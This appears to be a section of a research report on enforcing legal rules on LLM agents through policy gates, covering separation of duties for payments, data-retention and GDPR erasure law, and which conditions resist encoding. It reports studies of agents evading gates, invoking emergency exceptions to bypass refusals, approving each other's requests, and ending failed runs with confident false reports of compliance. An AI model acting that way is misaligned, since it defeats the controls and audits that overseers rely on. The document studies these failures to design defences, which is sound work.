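*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the effect of separating duties for agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer. The same structure applies to payments, though the tests did not involve them. A planner proposes an action, a gate decides on it, an executor checks the approval again before acting, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of what will run and works only once.

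The table shows how often attempts to get around the rules succeeded and how often the system refused legitimate work. The sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files a program may change.

| Configuration | Evasion attempts that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
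| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles accounts for much of the improvement, but the last large drop came from the sandbox. The nearest equivalent in finance may be an account limit that the bank enforces regardless of what the company's software requests. Six of the 54 legitimate tasks were refused, all because the gate and the sandbox had different rules about which folders the agent could use, not because the roles were separated.

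These success rates assume that every request for confirmation was granted, because Jing reasoned that a lone agent could approve itself. A person who sometimes refuses would lower them. The 7.7% also comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 66 of the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect, but they were different commands from the ones the model had predicted.

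Two smaller results are relevant to payments. Rechecking the contents just before execution blocked 90.3% of attempts to alter or misuse an approval, up from 61.3%, which supports binding approvals in the way Gong and colleagues propose. The log lost 9.7% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did, but a lock that Jing added eliminated the loss. A history-based rule depends on such a log. If the record of who entered an invoice is missing, the rule above blocks a legitimate approval. A missing payment record makes the cumulative total too low, so a split payment can get through.

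### When two agents are not independent

The approval rule compares people, but a log of agent activity usually records accounts. If all of a company's agents share one service account, every step appears to come from the same party, and the gate blocks every approval by an agent. Giving each agent its own account removes these false denials but can introduce false allows. Ana could use one agent to enter an invoice and another to approve it, and the gate would allow the approval because the account names differ.

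The gate therefore needs a record of whom each agent acts for. In the design by Gong and colleagues, every agent instance has its own registered identity and a named human owner, so a rule can require different owners as well as different agents.

Even agents with different owners may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. An invoice with misleading text can fool both. Similarly, in the hospital trials by Lee and colleagues, the same request seemed to sway one model as both agent and judge. Shared documents can cause the same problem. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk threshold because a search returned an archived policy. A second agent that searched the same archive could easily confirm the error.

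A gate can require two agents to have different accounts, owners and models, but this doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The company can measure their independence by giving both the same set of faulty invoices and comparing which ones they miss. If each agent misses 5%, only 0.25% get past both when their errors are unrelated, compared with the full 5% when they miss the same invoices.

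### Should an agent count as the second person?

Agents can read every invoice in full, and they could provide a second check at a small company that cannot afford to hire another person to do it. Jing reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends separate agents at compliance boundaries and gives the example of one agent preparing financial transactions while another validates them. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models. Automated approval is not new. COSO's general framework describes software that approves an invoice for payment if its unit price is close enough to the price on the purchase order, and the PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the surrounding IT controls work.

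That precedent is stronger for fixed rules than for language models. A price comparison gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can repeat it. Jing had three models judge the same actions five times each, at the setting that should produce the least variation. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. COSO advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, which weakens the case for treating one as an approval.

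The existing texts also assume human controllers. COSO's framework divides duties among "different people", and the PCAOB has auditors test whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. Dividing duties deters fraud partly because an employee has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report it. Agents have no job to lose, and the separation can fail without collusion if the same false document misleads both agents. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Jing's experiments did not test whether separation of duties still works when agents collude.

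Requiring human approval does not guarantee a real check either, because of approval fatigue. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises matching human review and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. In accounts payable, a fixed rule could approve invoices that match both a purchase order and a delivery record. An agent could check the rest for anomalies, but its approval would not count as the second person's. People would approve new suppliers, changed bank details and payments above the cumulative limit, where mistakes or fraud are likely to cost the most.

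For those human approvals, approvePayment must also require that the approver's identity come from a person's own sign-in, through a channel no agent can use. Otherwise, an agent working under Carla's account could supply the second signature without Carla seeing the invoice.

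## Can data-retention law be encoded?

A gate can enforce only part of data-retention law, although this looks like the easiest of the three test cases because the rules consist mostly of record types and dates. A gate that has the right dates can refuse a deletion that comes too early, but it can't make a required deletion happen, since it only responds to calls. Some laws also forbid deletion before a date, while others require it once the purpose for keeping the data has ended, and one record can fall under both.

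### Minimum periods and their starting dates

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets how long brokers and dealers must keep dozens of types of records (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). Accounting firms that audit public companies or investment funds must keep audit and review records for seven years under a separate rule (eCFR, *Retention of audit and review records*). HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to keep their security policies and related documentation for six years (GPO, 2020), and its Privacy Rule has a matching clause (Bricker, *HIPAA Regulations*).

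| Record | Minimum period | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's daily record of trades | 6 years | No event named |
| Broker's business communications | 3 years | No event named |
| Terms on which a customer opened and held an account | 6 years | Closing of the account |
| Broker's compliance manual | 3 years | End of the manual's use |
| Broker's articles of incorporation | Life of the firm | Not applicable |
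| Audit records | 7 years | End of the audit or review |
| HIPAA policies and documentation | 6 years | Creation or last day in effect, whichever is later |

Several of these retention periods start long after the record is created. HIPAA Journal gives the example of a policy that a hospital replaces after three years and must then keep for six more, or nine in total. A rule that counted six years from creation would let an agent delete that policy three years early, and delete any policy that had been in force for more than six years. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records themselves, so it provides no basis for a six-year rule on patient charts.

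One document can also belong to two classes. A broker must keep a signed account agreement for three years because it is a written agreement, and for six years after the account closes because it records the account's terms. Both periods are minimums, so the encoder should use whichever ends later.

The clause on customers' personal details is harder to interpret. It requires firms to keep these details for six years from the day the account closed or the day the firm "collected, provided, replaced, or updated" them, whichever is earlier. Under a literal reading, the period for an address collected in 2018 and never changed ended in 2024, even if the account is still open. Someone encoding the rule cautiously would start the six years only when the firm replaces the address or closes the account, but that is stricter than the literal text.

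Drafts are another source of wrong dates. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2002) proposed a five-year period for audit records, but the final 2003 rule set seven years. An encoding based on the proposal would have allowed deletion two years too soon.

Rule 17a-4 also lets brokers store electronic records either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail from which they can re-create any changed or deleted record. The non-erasable format protects records even if the gate fails, which is useful when an agent has a deletion tool. However, a firm cannot set the final expiry date of an account agreement when it stores it, because it does not know when the customer will leave. If the firm guesses too late a date, it may be unable to delete the agreement when another law requires deletion.

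The audit trail must include, "if applicable", the identity of the individual who changed or deleted a record. When an agent makes the change or deletion, the firm has to decide whose identity to log. Logging both the agent and the person it acts for is safer.

### Duties to delete

The main European duties to delete come from the GDPR. Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data* (2016), lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require, so removing the identifying details can be enough. Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), requires erasure "without undue delay" on several grounds, for instance when the data are no longer necessary or when a person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains. It gives people a right to obtain erasure and separately obliges the organisation to erase, so a firm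 that waits for a request may already be late.

One exception to Article 17 applies where an organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU law or the law of a member state. An American rule such as 17a-4 does not qualify by itself. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, summarises the exception as "compliance with a legal obligation". An encoder who worked from that summary could wrongly let the American rule override a European's erasure request.

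Another exception covers the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". Every exception applies only as far as the organisation needs the data, so a broker might have to keep a client's agreement and erase the marketing preferences stored with it.

### Legal holds

Under case law, an American company must preserve relevant evidence once litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a court may do when a party loses electronic evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court may impose sanctions only if it finds that the party should have preserved the information, that the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace the information. Because the rule does not create the duty to preserve, someone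 encoding it cannot use it to determine when that duty begins.

An ordinary letter can trigger the duty to preserve evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, recounts a case in which a supermarket destroyed video evidence about a customer's fall. Ten days after the accident, the store had notice that she had hired a lawyer to pursue a claim. The judge rejected the store's argument that employees do not always follow policies. A gate in that store would have had no information about the letter unless someone had entered a hold.

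Holds also extend to data in other companies' systems if the party has a contractual right to obtain it. Courts have sanctioned a party that stopped paying a storage provider, after which the data disappeared. An agent that cancels unused subscriptions could cause the same loss without calling a deletion tool. The gate therefore has to check for holds before allowing any call that deletes data, closes an account, or ends a storage contract.

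A litigation hold is independent of a statutory retention period. According to the committee note to Rule 37(e), a duty to keep information under some other law does not necessarily create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit. A hold also does not end when the statutory period expires, so the gate has to test both.

### An order of precedence

For a firm subject to all these laws, a workable decision rule has four steps:

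1. If a legal hold covers the record, refuse deletion.
2. If a statutory minimum is still running, refuse deletion. If the GDPR also requires erasure and no exception applies, send the conflict to a lawyer.
3. If the purpose has ended or another ground for erasure applies, and no exception covers the record, require deletion.
4. Otherwise, let the firm keep or delete the record under its own schedule.

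The gate can test the hold or the statutory minimum first. Either one blocks deletion, so the order affects only the reason it logs. Putting both ahead of the GDPR is more debatable. The legal-claims exception supports a hold on a European's data only to the extent that the data are needed for the claim, and a lawyer should confirm that need when issuing the hold.

The GDPR's exceptions to erasure may not cover the American minimum retention period. Suppose a client in Dublin asks an American broker to erase her account agreement four years after closing her account. Rule 17a-4 forbids deletion, and the GDPR may require it. The broker might find an Irish or EU law that also requires it to keep the agreement, or it might need the agreement to defend a claim. If neither is true, the two rules conflict. Refusing deletion while a lawyer decides is sensible because the firm can delete the agreement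 later but cannot recover it once deleted, though the delay may itself breach the GDPR.

The prohibitions in the first two steps fit into one Cedar rule, with dates again written as whole numbers:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deleteRecord",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has on_hold &&
  context has minimum_end &&
  context has today &&
  context.on_hold == false &&
  context.today > context.minimum_end
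};
```

While the account is open, the record has no "minimum_end", so the rule blocks deletion. The records system, not the agent, must supply all three facts. The third step needs a scheduler outside the gate.

### One account agreement, 2018 to 2026

Suppose the SEC-registered broker also offers accounts to people in Ireland, so the GDPR applies to their data. It deletes expired records in a batch on the last day of each month. Its lawyers have decided that it has no reason to keep account agreements beyond the American minimum retention period unless a dispute arises.

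| Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2018 | A client in Dublin opens an account and signs the agreement | Keep; no end date yet |
| 30 September 2019 | She closes the account, which starts the six-year clock | Keep until the end of 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | The statutory minimum has expired and no purpose remains | Delete; the scheduler adds the agreement to the batch for 31 October |
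| 6 October 2025 | She asks the firm to erase her data | Delete without undue delay |
| 14 October 2025 | Another former client threatens to sue over the 2018 fee terms, and the firm's lawyer puts a hold on every agreement signed that year | Keep |
| 31 October 2025 | The batch runs | Refuse deletion; suspend the job |
| 18 May 2026 | The dispute is settled and the lawyer releases the hold | Delete now |
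| 20 May 2026 | The firm confirms that no copies remain | Close the request |

The answer changes on 14 October even though the record and the client have not. If the scheduler had checked for holds only when it built the list on 1 October, the batch would have destroyed evidence. The gate has to check again immediately before each deletion, much as a payment system should recheck an approval just before releasing the money.

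The refusal on 31 October can also result in the agreement being kept too long. If the scheduler treats the refused job as finished, nothing will delete the agreement after the hold ends. The job has to stay suspended until the release of the hold restarts it.

The hold also creates a new deadline that the scheduler has to track. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a firm that does not act on a request must tell the person why within a month of receiving it, here by 6 November.

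### Making a required deletion happen

*Time-limits for storage and review* (2016), an article in the EU's directive on police and criminal-justice data, requires member states to set time limits for erasing data or periodically reviewing whether to keep it, and to have procedures for enforcing those limits.

The scheduler depends on trigger events from other systems. In the example, the account system has to report the closure in 2019. If that message is lost, the agreement never gets an end date and the gate keeps refusing to delete it. Nobody sees an error, because every refusal follows the rule. A regular search for records that have no end date and belong to customers who have been inactive for years would catch many such cases.

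The firm also has to check that the deletion worked. A tool may report success after removing a record from the main database while copies remain in backups, search indexes, a supplier's system or an agent's memory. Article 5 makes the firm responsible for demonstrating compliance, so it needs a record of the deletion. This can list the deleted record's number, the date, the ground for deletion and the systems checked. If it also included the deleted record's contents, the firm would still have the data it was supposed to erase.

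An agent can find copies of the data and call the deletion tool, but an ordinary scheduled program should track the deadline. It does so more reliably than an agent and can alert a person if a deletion has not finished by a set date.

### Facts that a person has to supply

A record's **classification** determines its retention period. Brokers must keep communications relating to their "business as such", a phrase that Rule 17a-4 barely defines. A message about lunch is probably outside it, though perhaps not if the lunch is with a client. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. The audit rule has a similar difficulty because accountants must keep documents that contradict their final conclusions on a "significant matter", and they judge significance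 from the facts and circumstances.

Firms can avoid the question by keeping everything, though this violates the GDPR. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) blames current American rules for "massive over-retention". SIFMA represents the securities industry, which would save money under looser rules, and its evidence comes from small informal surveys. Still, American law gives firms a clear incentive to keep too much, because it punishes a missing record more readily than an unnecessary one.

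Deciding when a purpose has ended also takes judgment, but a firm can make that decision once for each category of data. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, describes organisations that use standard review periods or a plan stating when to erase each category. A scheduler can then work from those dates. Helbing adds that an organisation may not keep data in reserve for unspecified future purposes. A general worry that some client might sue is therefore a weak reason to keep every client's file. A firm has a much better reason to keep a particular client's file if that client has complained.

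A lawyer needs to decide the scope of a hold. In the example, the threatened lawsuit concerned standard fee terms, so one copy of the agreement with the client's name removed might have been enough. If so, the legal-claims exception would not have covered the Dublin client's own copy, and the firm should have erased it in October. But if the dispute was about which clients had accepted the terms, the firm would have needed all the signed copies.

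A language model could search for documents that match a legal hold, but any document it missed could still be deleted. A reasonable rule would let the model add documents to a hold but allow only a lawyer to remove them. The model's mistakes would then more often cause excess retention, which a lawyer can correct, than lost evidence.

### Prompts, outputs, memory and tool logs

Agents create data of their own, and the law has few special rules for it. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) covers a panel of securities lawyers and compliance specialists who said that neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, had set AI-specific retention requirements by July 2026. The panel said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

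FINRA has recommended that firms log generative AI prompts and outputs but has not made this a general recordkeeping duty. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, and Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the suggested practices include this logging and tracking which model version a firm used and when. Archive Intel, an archiving vendor, points out that the relevant sentence lists practices a firm "may want to consider" and concerns the firm's oversight of its own AI. Some commentators took the report to extend recordkeeping law to every prompt. Archive Intel profits from archiving and has no obvious reason to play down the duty, which makes its reading more credible.

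FINRA pays more attention to agents in its next annual report. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA warns of agents' "limited auditability" and lists detailed activity logs, again as a suggested practice.

Whether a particular trace is a record depends mostly on how the firm uses it. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication, depending on its audience and distribution. The lawyers in *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) treat customer chatbots as the clear case and answer "it depends" for much of the rest. In the table below, the entries for prompts and outputs largely follow the lawyers' discussion, and those for memory and tool logs apply the wording of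 Rule 17a-4 to agents.

| Trace | Probably a record | Probably not, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A customer's message to the firm's chatbot | An employee's question that resembles a web search |
| Output | A reply to a customer, or evidence of a compliance check | A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere |
| Memory | The only copy of a customer's instruction | A summary of records the firm already keeps |
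| Tool log | A supervisor's approval of an outgoing message | Failed searches and retries |

The approval in the last row counts as a record because Rule 17a-4 covers communications "and any approvals thereof". The gate's own rules may be records too. If a hospital keeps its access policy only as Cedar code, HIPAA's documentation rule seems to require the hospital to keep each old version for six years after replacing it.

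Diana and colleagues report that some organisations keep their AI assistant's data longer in the software where it originates because they do not know how regulators will react. This is a precaution with little downside for an American broker, but for data about Europeans it conflicts with storage limitation and with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should process only the data its purposes require. An agent that reads 50 customer files to answer one question may copy all 50 into its log, where they can outlast the originals.

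Courts can also suspend the deletion of such logs. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and the company's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. A company that runs agents needs to be able to stop automatic deletion when a court orders it. It also needs to be able to stop agent memory from overwriting itself, because an overwrite may destroy evidence without producing a tool call for the gate to check.

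Careful log design can reduce the conflict. A tool log can record which version of a document an agent read, when, under which rule and on whose behalf, without copying the text. An auditor can open the document for as long as the firm lawfully keeps it, and once the firm erases it, the log no longer gives access to its contents. This does not work for customer conversations, because the words themselves are the record. Conversations need their own retention class, with an end date and a field for holds, from the moment the agent creates them.

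## Which parts of a regulation resist encoding, and what can be done with them?

A legal condition resists encoding when its wording is open to interpretation, when the gate lacks a necessary fact, or when the harm does not come from any single tool call. Organisations can handle these conditions by writing a narrower rule, recording a person's decision, using a second model to assess the case, or reviewing the action afterwards. The right choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a mistake.

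### How much of a policy a program can enforce

The best available count comes from company-style policies. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether tool-using agents behave safely. Forty-nine state no safety requirement, and 19 give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe", so 85% state nothing verifiable. Five benchmarks contain general rules precise enough to verify, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as serving airline customers.

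Hong and colleagues then took two of those five policies, added a medical one, and sorted the requirements by whether ordinary software could enforce them.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Electronic medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

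Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple checks, such as comparing a call's arguments with the database or asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue. The other five, all medical, need a record of earlier calls or a way to track where data goes.

The remaining 26% fall into four groups. Some govern style, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some forbid the agent to state anything that neither the user nor a tool has supplied. Others prescribe the order of steps in a conversation. The last group requires common sense, as when an airline agent must judge whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Only this last group poses a difficulty closely resembling that of encoding a statute.

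The 74% is therefore a poor guide to law. Companies write such policies for someone to follow. A language model drafted the medical policy, which Mondl and colleagues later translated into Cedar. Hong and colleagues also left out requirements that an agent's behaviour cannot satisfy, such as a ban on storing personal data persistently. Data-protection law contains many such requirements. Garg and colleagues' figure for HIPAA clauses was only about a fifth.

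Where a program can enforce a rule, doing so seems to have little downside. When the policy was only in the prompt, agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks made those violations impossible, and task success did not fall in any test. For the in-car assistant, it rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the agent could learn from each refusal what to correct.

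### Open-textured words

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". HIPAA's rule limiting PHI to what a purpose reasonably needs is also open-textured. Someone encoding such a rule has to decide the doubtful cases in advance, while a court can wait until one arises.

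Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core cases are open to doubt, because nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 am while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. A gate that tested for sleep would stop the passenger and let the other man stay, although the law seems meant to do the opposite.

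Fuller's objection is the harder one for a gate to handle. An encoder who knows that bicycles are a doubtful case can have the gate refer them to a person, but the gate would treat the memorial truck as an ordinary vehicle. Schauer sees a deeper disagreement about how formal law should be, since legal systems can differ in how strictly they apply a rule's words when the result seems wrong. A gate always applies them strictly, which works better for a payment limit than for access to records in an emergency.

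The best remedy is to encode the cases that are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden, refer the rest to a person, and store each decision so that the next similar case gets the same answer. Courts do this through precedent, which *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes as the way Hart's system gradually fills in the meaning of a rule. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that even if judges' moral and political theories determine what a rule means, someone can still formalise the meaning they arrive at. This approach takes the most work at the start, when there are few stored decisions and people have to make most of them. Staff also need a way to challenge refusals in supposedly clear cases, so that an exception like the memorial truck can reach someone with the authority to allow it.

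### Purpose and belief

Some conditions depend on why a person acts or what the person believes, and no database field records these subjective predicates. People usually infer intention from something visible, such as the blanket in Fuller's station. A gate can likewise check a stand-in, such as the billing agent's claim number, but it will then refuse honest purposes that are unusual and accept dishonest ones that come with the right paperwork.

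The alternative is a signed statement from a named person, which takes that person's time and may still be untrue.

### Exceptions and conflicts between laws

A legal exception withdraws a conclusion that the general rule supported, and the exception may be in another paragraph or another statute. The general rule is not safe to run until the encoder has found its exceptions.

Agents add a further danger because they can use an exception to get around a refusal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The most common method in a sample of 178 violations was to use an emergency or exception option after the normal route had failed, which happened in 52 cases. A gate should therefore test an exception's conditions as strictly as the rule's, using facts that the agent cannot supply.

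Two laws can also apply at once and give opposite answers. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) uses thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international instruments, which make 78 pairs to check for conflicts. Lawyers can write an order of precedence for the conflicts they find. For conflicts the order doesn't cover, the gate can take the reversible course and alert a lawyer, as it would with conflicting retention duties, but the delay may breach one of the laws.

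### Facts the gate cannot see

A gate can't enforce even a clear rule if it lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. HR has temporarily put a file called "Team Reference Sheet" in the folder, and it contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. Nothing the agent can read, including the file's name, reveals the restriction.

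The benchmark has 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones. The hidden facts include a document's permitted audience, whether a contact still works with the company, and whether an email thread relates to a live legal matter. The users are cooperative and the requests look ordinary. Across five models, agents broke the policy in 286 of 300 runs of the risky cases (95.3%). When Wu and Gong put the general rules in the prompt but still withheld the facts about particular files and people, the figure fell to 122 (40.7%), with rates for individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. Their original prompt told agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised all of these numbers.

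They then ran two automatic checks on the actions agents had taken without the rules in their prompt. One searched the visible text for signs such as dollar amounts and words about pay. The other, Sentinel, could consult a database of the hidden facts. It treats each call as a proposed change to a map of people, documents and projects, applies it to a temporary copy, and tests the result against seven conditions.

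| Check | Violations caught, of 304 | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search of visible text | 122 (40%) | 5 |
| Sentinel, with the hidden facts | 267 (88%) | 5 |

Sentinel's initial test was easy, because Wu and Gong wrote the cases, the database and the seven conditions, and the database was complete. In a more useful experiment, they deleted people and documents from the database at random. With 90% of the entries left, Sentinel caught on average 87% of the violations it had caught with the full database, and with half left, it caught 52%. Deleting only the best-connected outside contact lowered detection by 23 percentage points. The conditions were the same throughout, so better rule-writing could not have recovered the loss.

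The remedy is to connect the gate to the staff directory, the document system and other authoritative records, starting with the people and files that appear most often. This work is routine but ongoing, because the records keep changing.

The gate also has to distinguish "no" from "don't know". If a search of the legal-hold register finds nothing, the record may be free to delete, but if the register fails to respond, it is unknown whether a hold exists. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method, not backed by a controlled experiment, that would label every lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date, so that a failed or outdated lookup never counts as "no". The company would have to decide separately whether an empty result counts as "no", depending on how complete the source is. More work would also stop whenever a connected system is down.

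### Harm from calls that are each permitted

In another of Wu and Gong's cases, an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then emails a summary of both to an outside contact. Each reading is lawful, and the recipient may lawfully receive some of the material. Split payments have the same structure.

To catch such harm, the gate needs a record of what the agent did earlier. Sentinel lists everything the agent has read in the session and treats every outgoing email as if it contained all of that material. This stops the summary, but it can also stop an unrelated email to the same contact, because the gate cannot detect which documents the model used. It will block more lawful messages as the session gets longer. Starting a new session for each task keeps the list short, but lets through any harm that builds up across sessions.

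### Actions outside the monitored tools

Chat replies bypass the gate, and an agent can also bypass it by using a general command tool to reach a database the gate was supposed to protect. Sentinel does not check replies either. If a user types a confidential figure into the chat and the agent puts it in an email, Sentinel detects it only if the email contains the exact amount or percentage.

A gate that checks replies still has to evaluate free text, which programs do badly. Removing general-purpose tools is usually more effective. In Hong and colleagues' ordinary medical tasks, agents that could send any request to the records system broke an enforceable rule 39% of the time. With eight purpose-built tools instead, and without a gate, they broke one 23% of the time. Task success fell from 64% to 59%, then rose to 67% with a gate. The lasting drawback is reduced flexibility, because someone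 must build a new tool for each new kind of work.

### Law that changes

An encoding reflects the law on one date. An amendment changes the text, and new guidance changes how an agency reads it. A court judgment can change what the regulation permits without changing the text or the guidance, so a program that compares old and new versions of these documents would miss the change.

Song's method gives each rule a permanent identifier and attaches test cases to it. When the law changes, the rule's owner publishes a new version and reruns the tests for all the rules to check that the change has not broken another rule. But tests written under the old law will keep accepting the old answer until someone changes them. The organisation therefore needs someone to watch for judgments and guidance as well as amendments. It must also keep earlier versions, because an auditor who reviews a call from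 last March needs the rule that applied then.

### Four ways to handle a contested condition

Under one airline rule, an agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. If a customer writes, "Three hours late. What are you going to do about it?", reasonable people could disagree about whether that is an explicit request.

| Treatment | What happens | Likely mistake | Cost |
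|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower rule | The gate blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation" | It refuses customers who ask in other words | Lost legitimate work |
| Recorded human decision | A supervisor reads the conversation and enters yes or no, which the gate checks | The supervisor approves without reading | Staff time and delay |
| Model as judge | A second model reads the conversation and decides | It decides similar conversations differently | A model call each time and no guarantee |
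| Later audit | The payment goes out and an auditor reviews a sample | The auditor finds the error too late | Losses that the company cannot recover |

Hong and colleagues suggest the narrower rule as an engineering option, and it is the only treatment in the table that gives a guarantee. It works where refusing a request does little harm, but works badly where the refusal is itself a breach, as when a patient has a right to the record or a person has a right to erasure.

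**A human decision** helps only if the person has the relevant facts and the authority to decide. Wu and Gong point out that asking users to confirm a risky action achieves little if they do not know that the file involved is restricted. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) describes a finance task in which a $7,500 item needed a manager's approval, but the only approval came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up its author, but mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. A gate that compared the approver's account with a list of managers would have blocked it.

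**A model judge** is safest when it can refuse or escalate a call but cannot approve one that a fixed rule forbids. The fixed rules then hold no matter what the model does. The judge should also be able to answer "unclear". *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models can give implausible answers to legal questions when they must choose between yes and no, though they are less sensitive to wording than smaller models.

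**Audits** suit frequent actions that the organisation can reverse, such as small refunds, but not disclosures. Auditors should work from the tool logs, because agents' summaries are unreliable. In Panavas and colleagues' tests, nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook. An agent's stated reasoning may be more revealing. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) examined more than 6,000 violations by purchasing agents and found that the agent's reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. Searching the reasoning for mentions of the rule would miss the other 4%.

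### Could a capable model apply the law directly?

The case for relying on models starts from Fuller's point that words read without regard to their purpose produce absurd results. A fixed rule repeats its absurd result every time, while a model can read the whole regulation, with its exceptions and the latest guidance, and consider its purpose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that even a vague principle like "good for humanity" seems to have meaning for language models, which can use it to make safer decisions. Some judges already consult language models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". Supporters of the practice expect models to be more consistent than judges with dictionaries and closer to ordinary usage, while critics doubt the models' reliability.

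The strongest evidence comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt in a car accident, and the court must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps part of her damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. Some versions used a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. Others used a looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judges gave the expected legal answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, regardless of which party was more sympathetic. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and stronger models have appeared since.

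If a model applies a vague standard more faithfully than federal judges do, why should a hospital prefer a few lines of Cedar? One answer is that the experiment tested something easier than the penumbra. Scoring required a single correct answer, so the experiment treated the looser standard as pointing to the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the standard may leave judges room to choose, in which case some of the judges' "errors" were lawful. In their earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), an older model also followed precedent more strictly than judges did. These results suggest that models are excellent at following settled doctrine, but provide less evidence of the purposive judgment that Fuller wanted.

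GPT-5 also received the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of the authorities. A gate rarely has comparable information, and Wu and Gong's agents could not have worked out from legal skill alone that the Team Reference Sheet was restricted.

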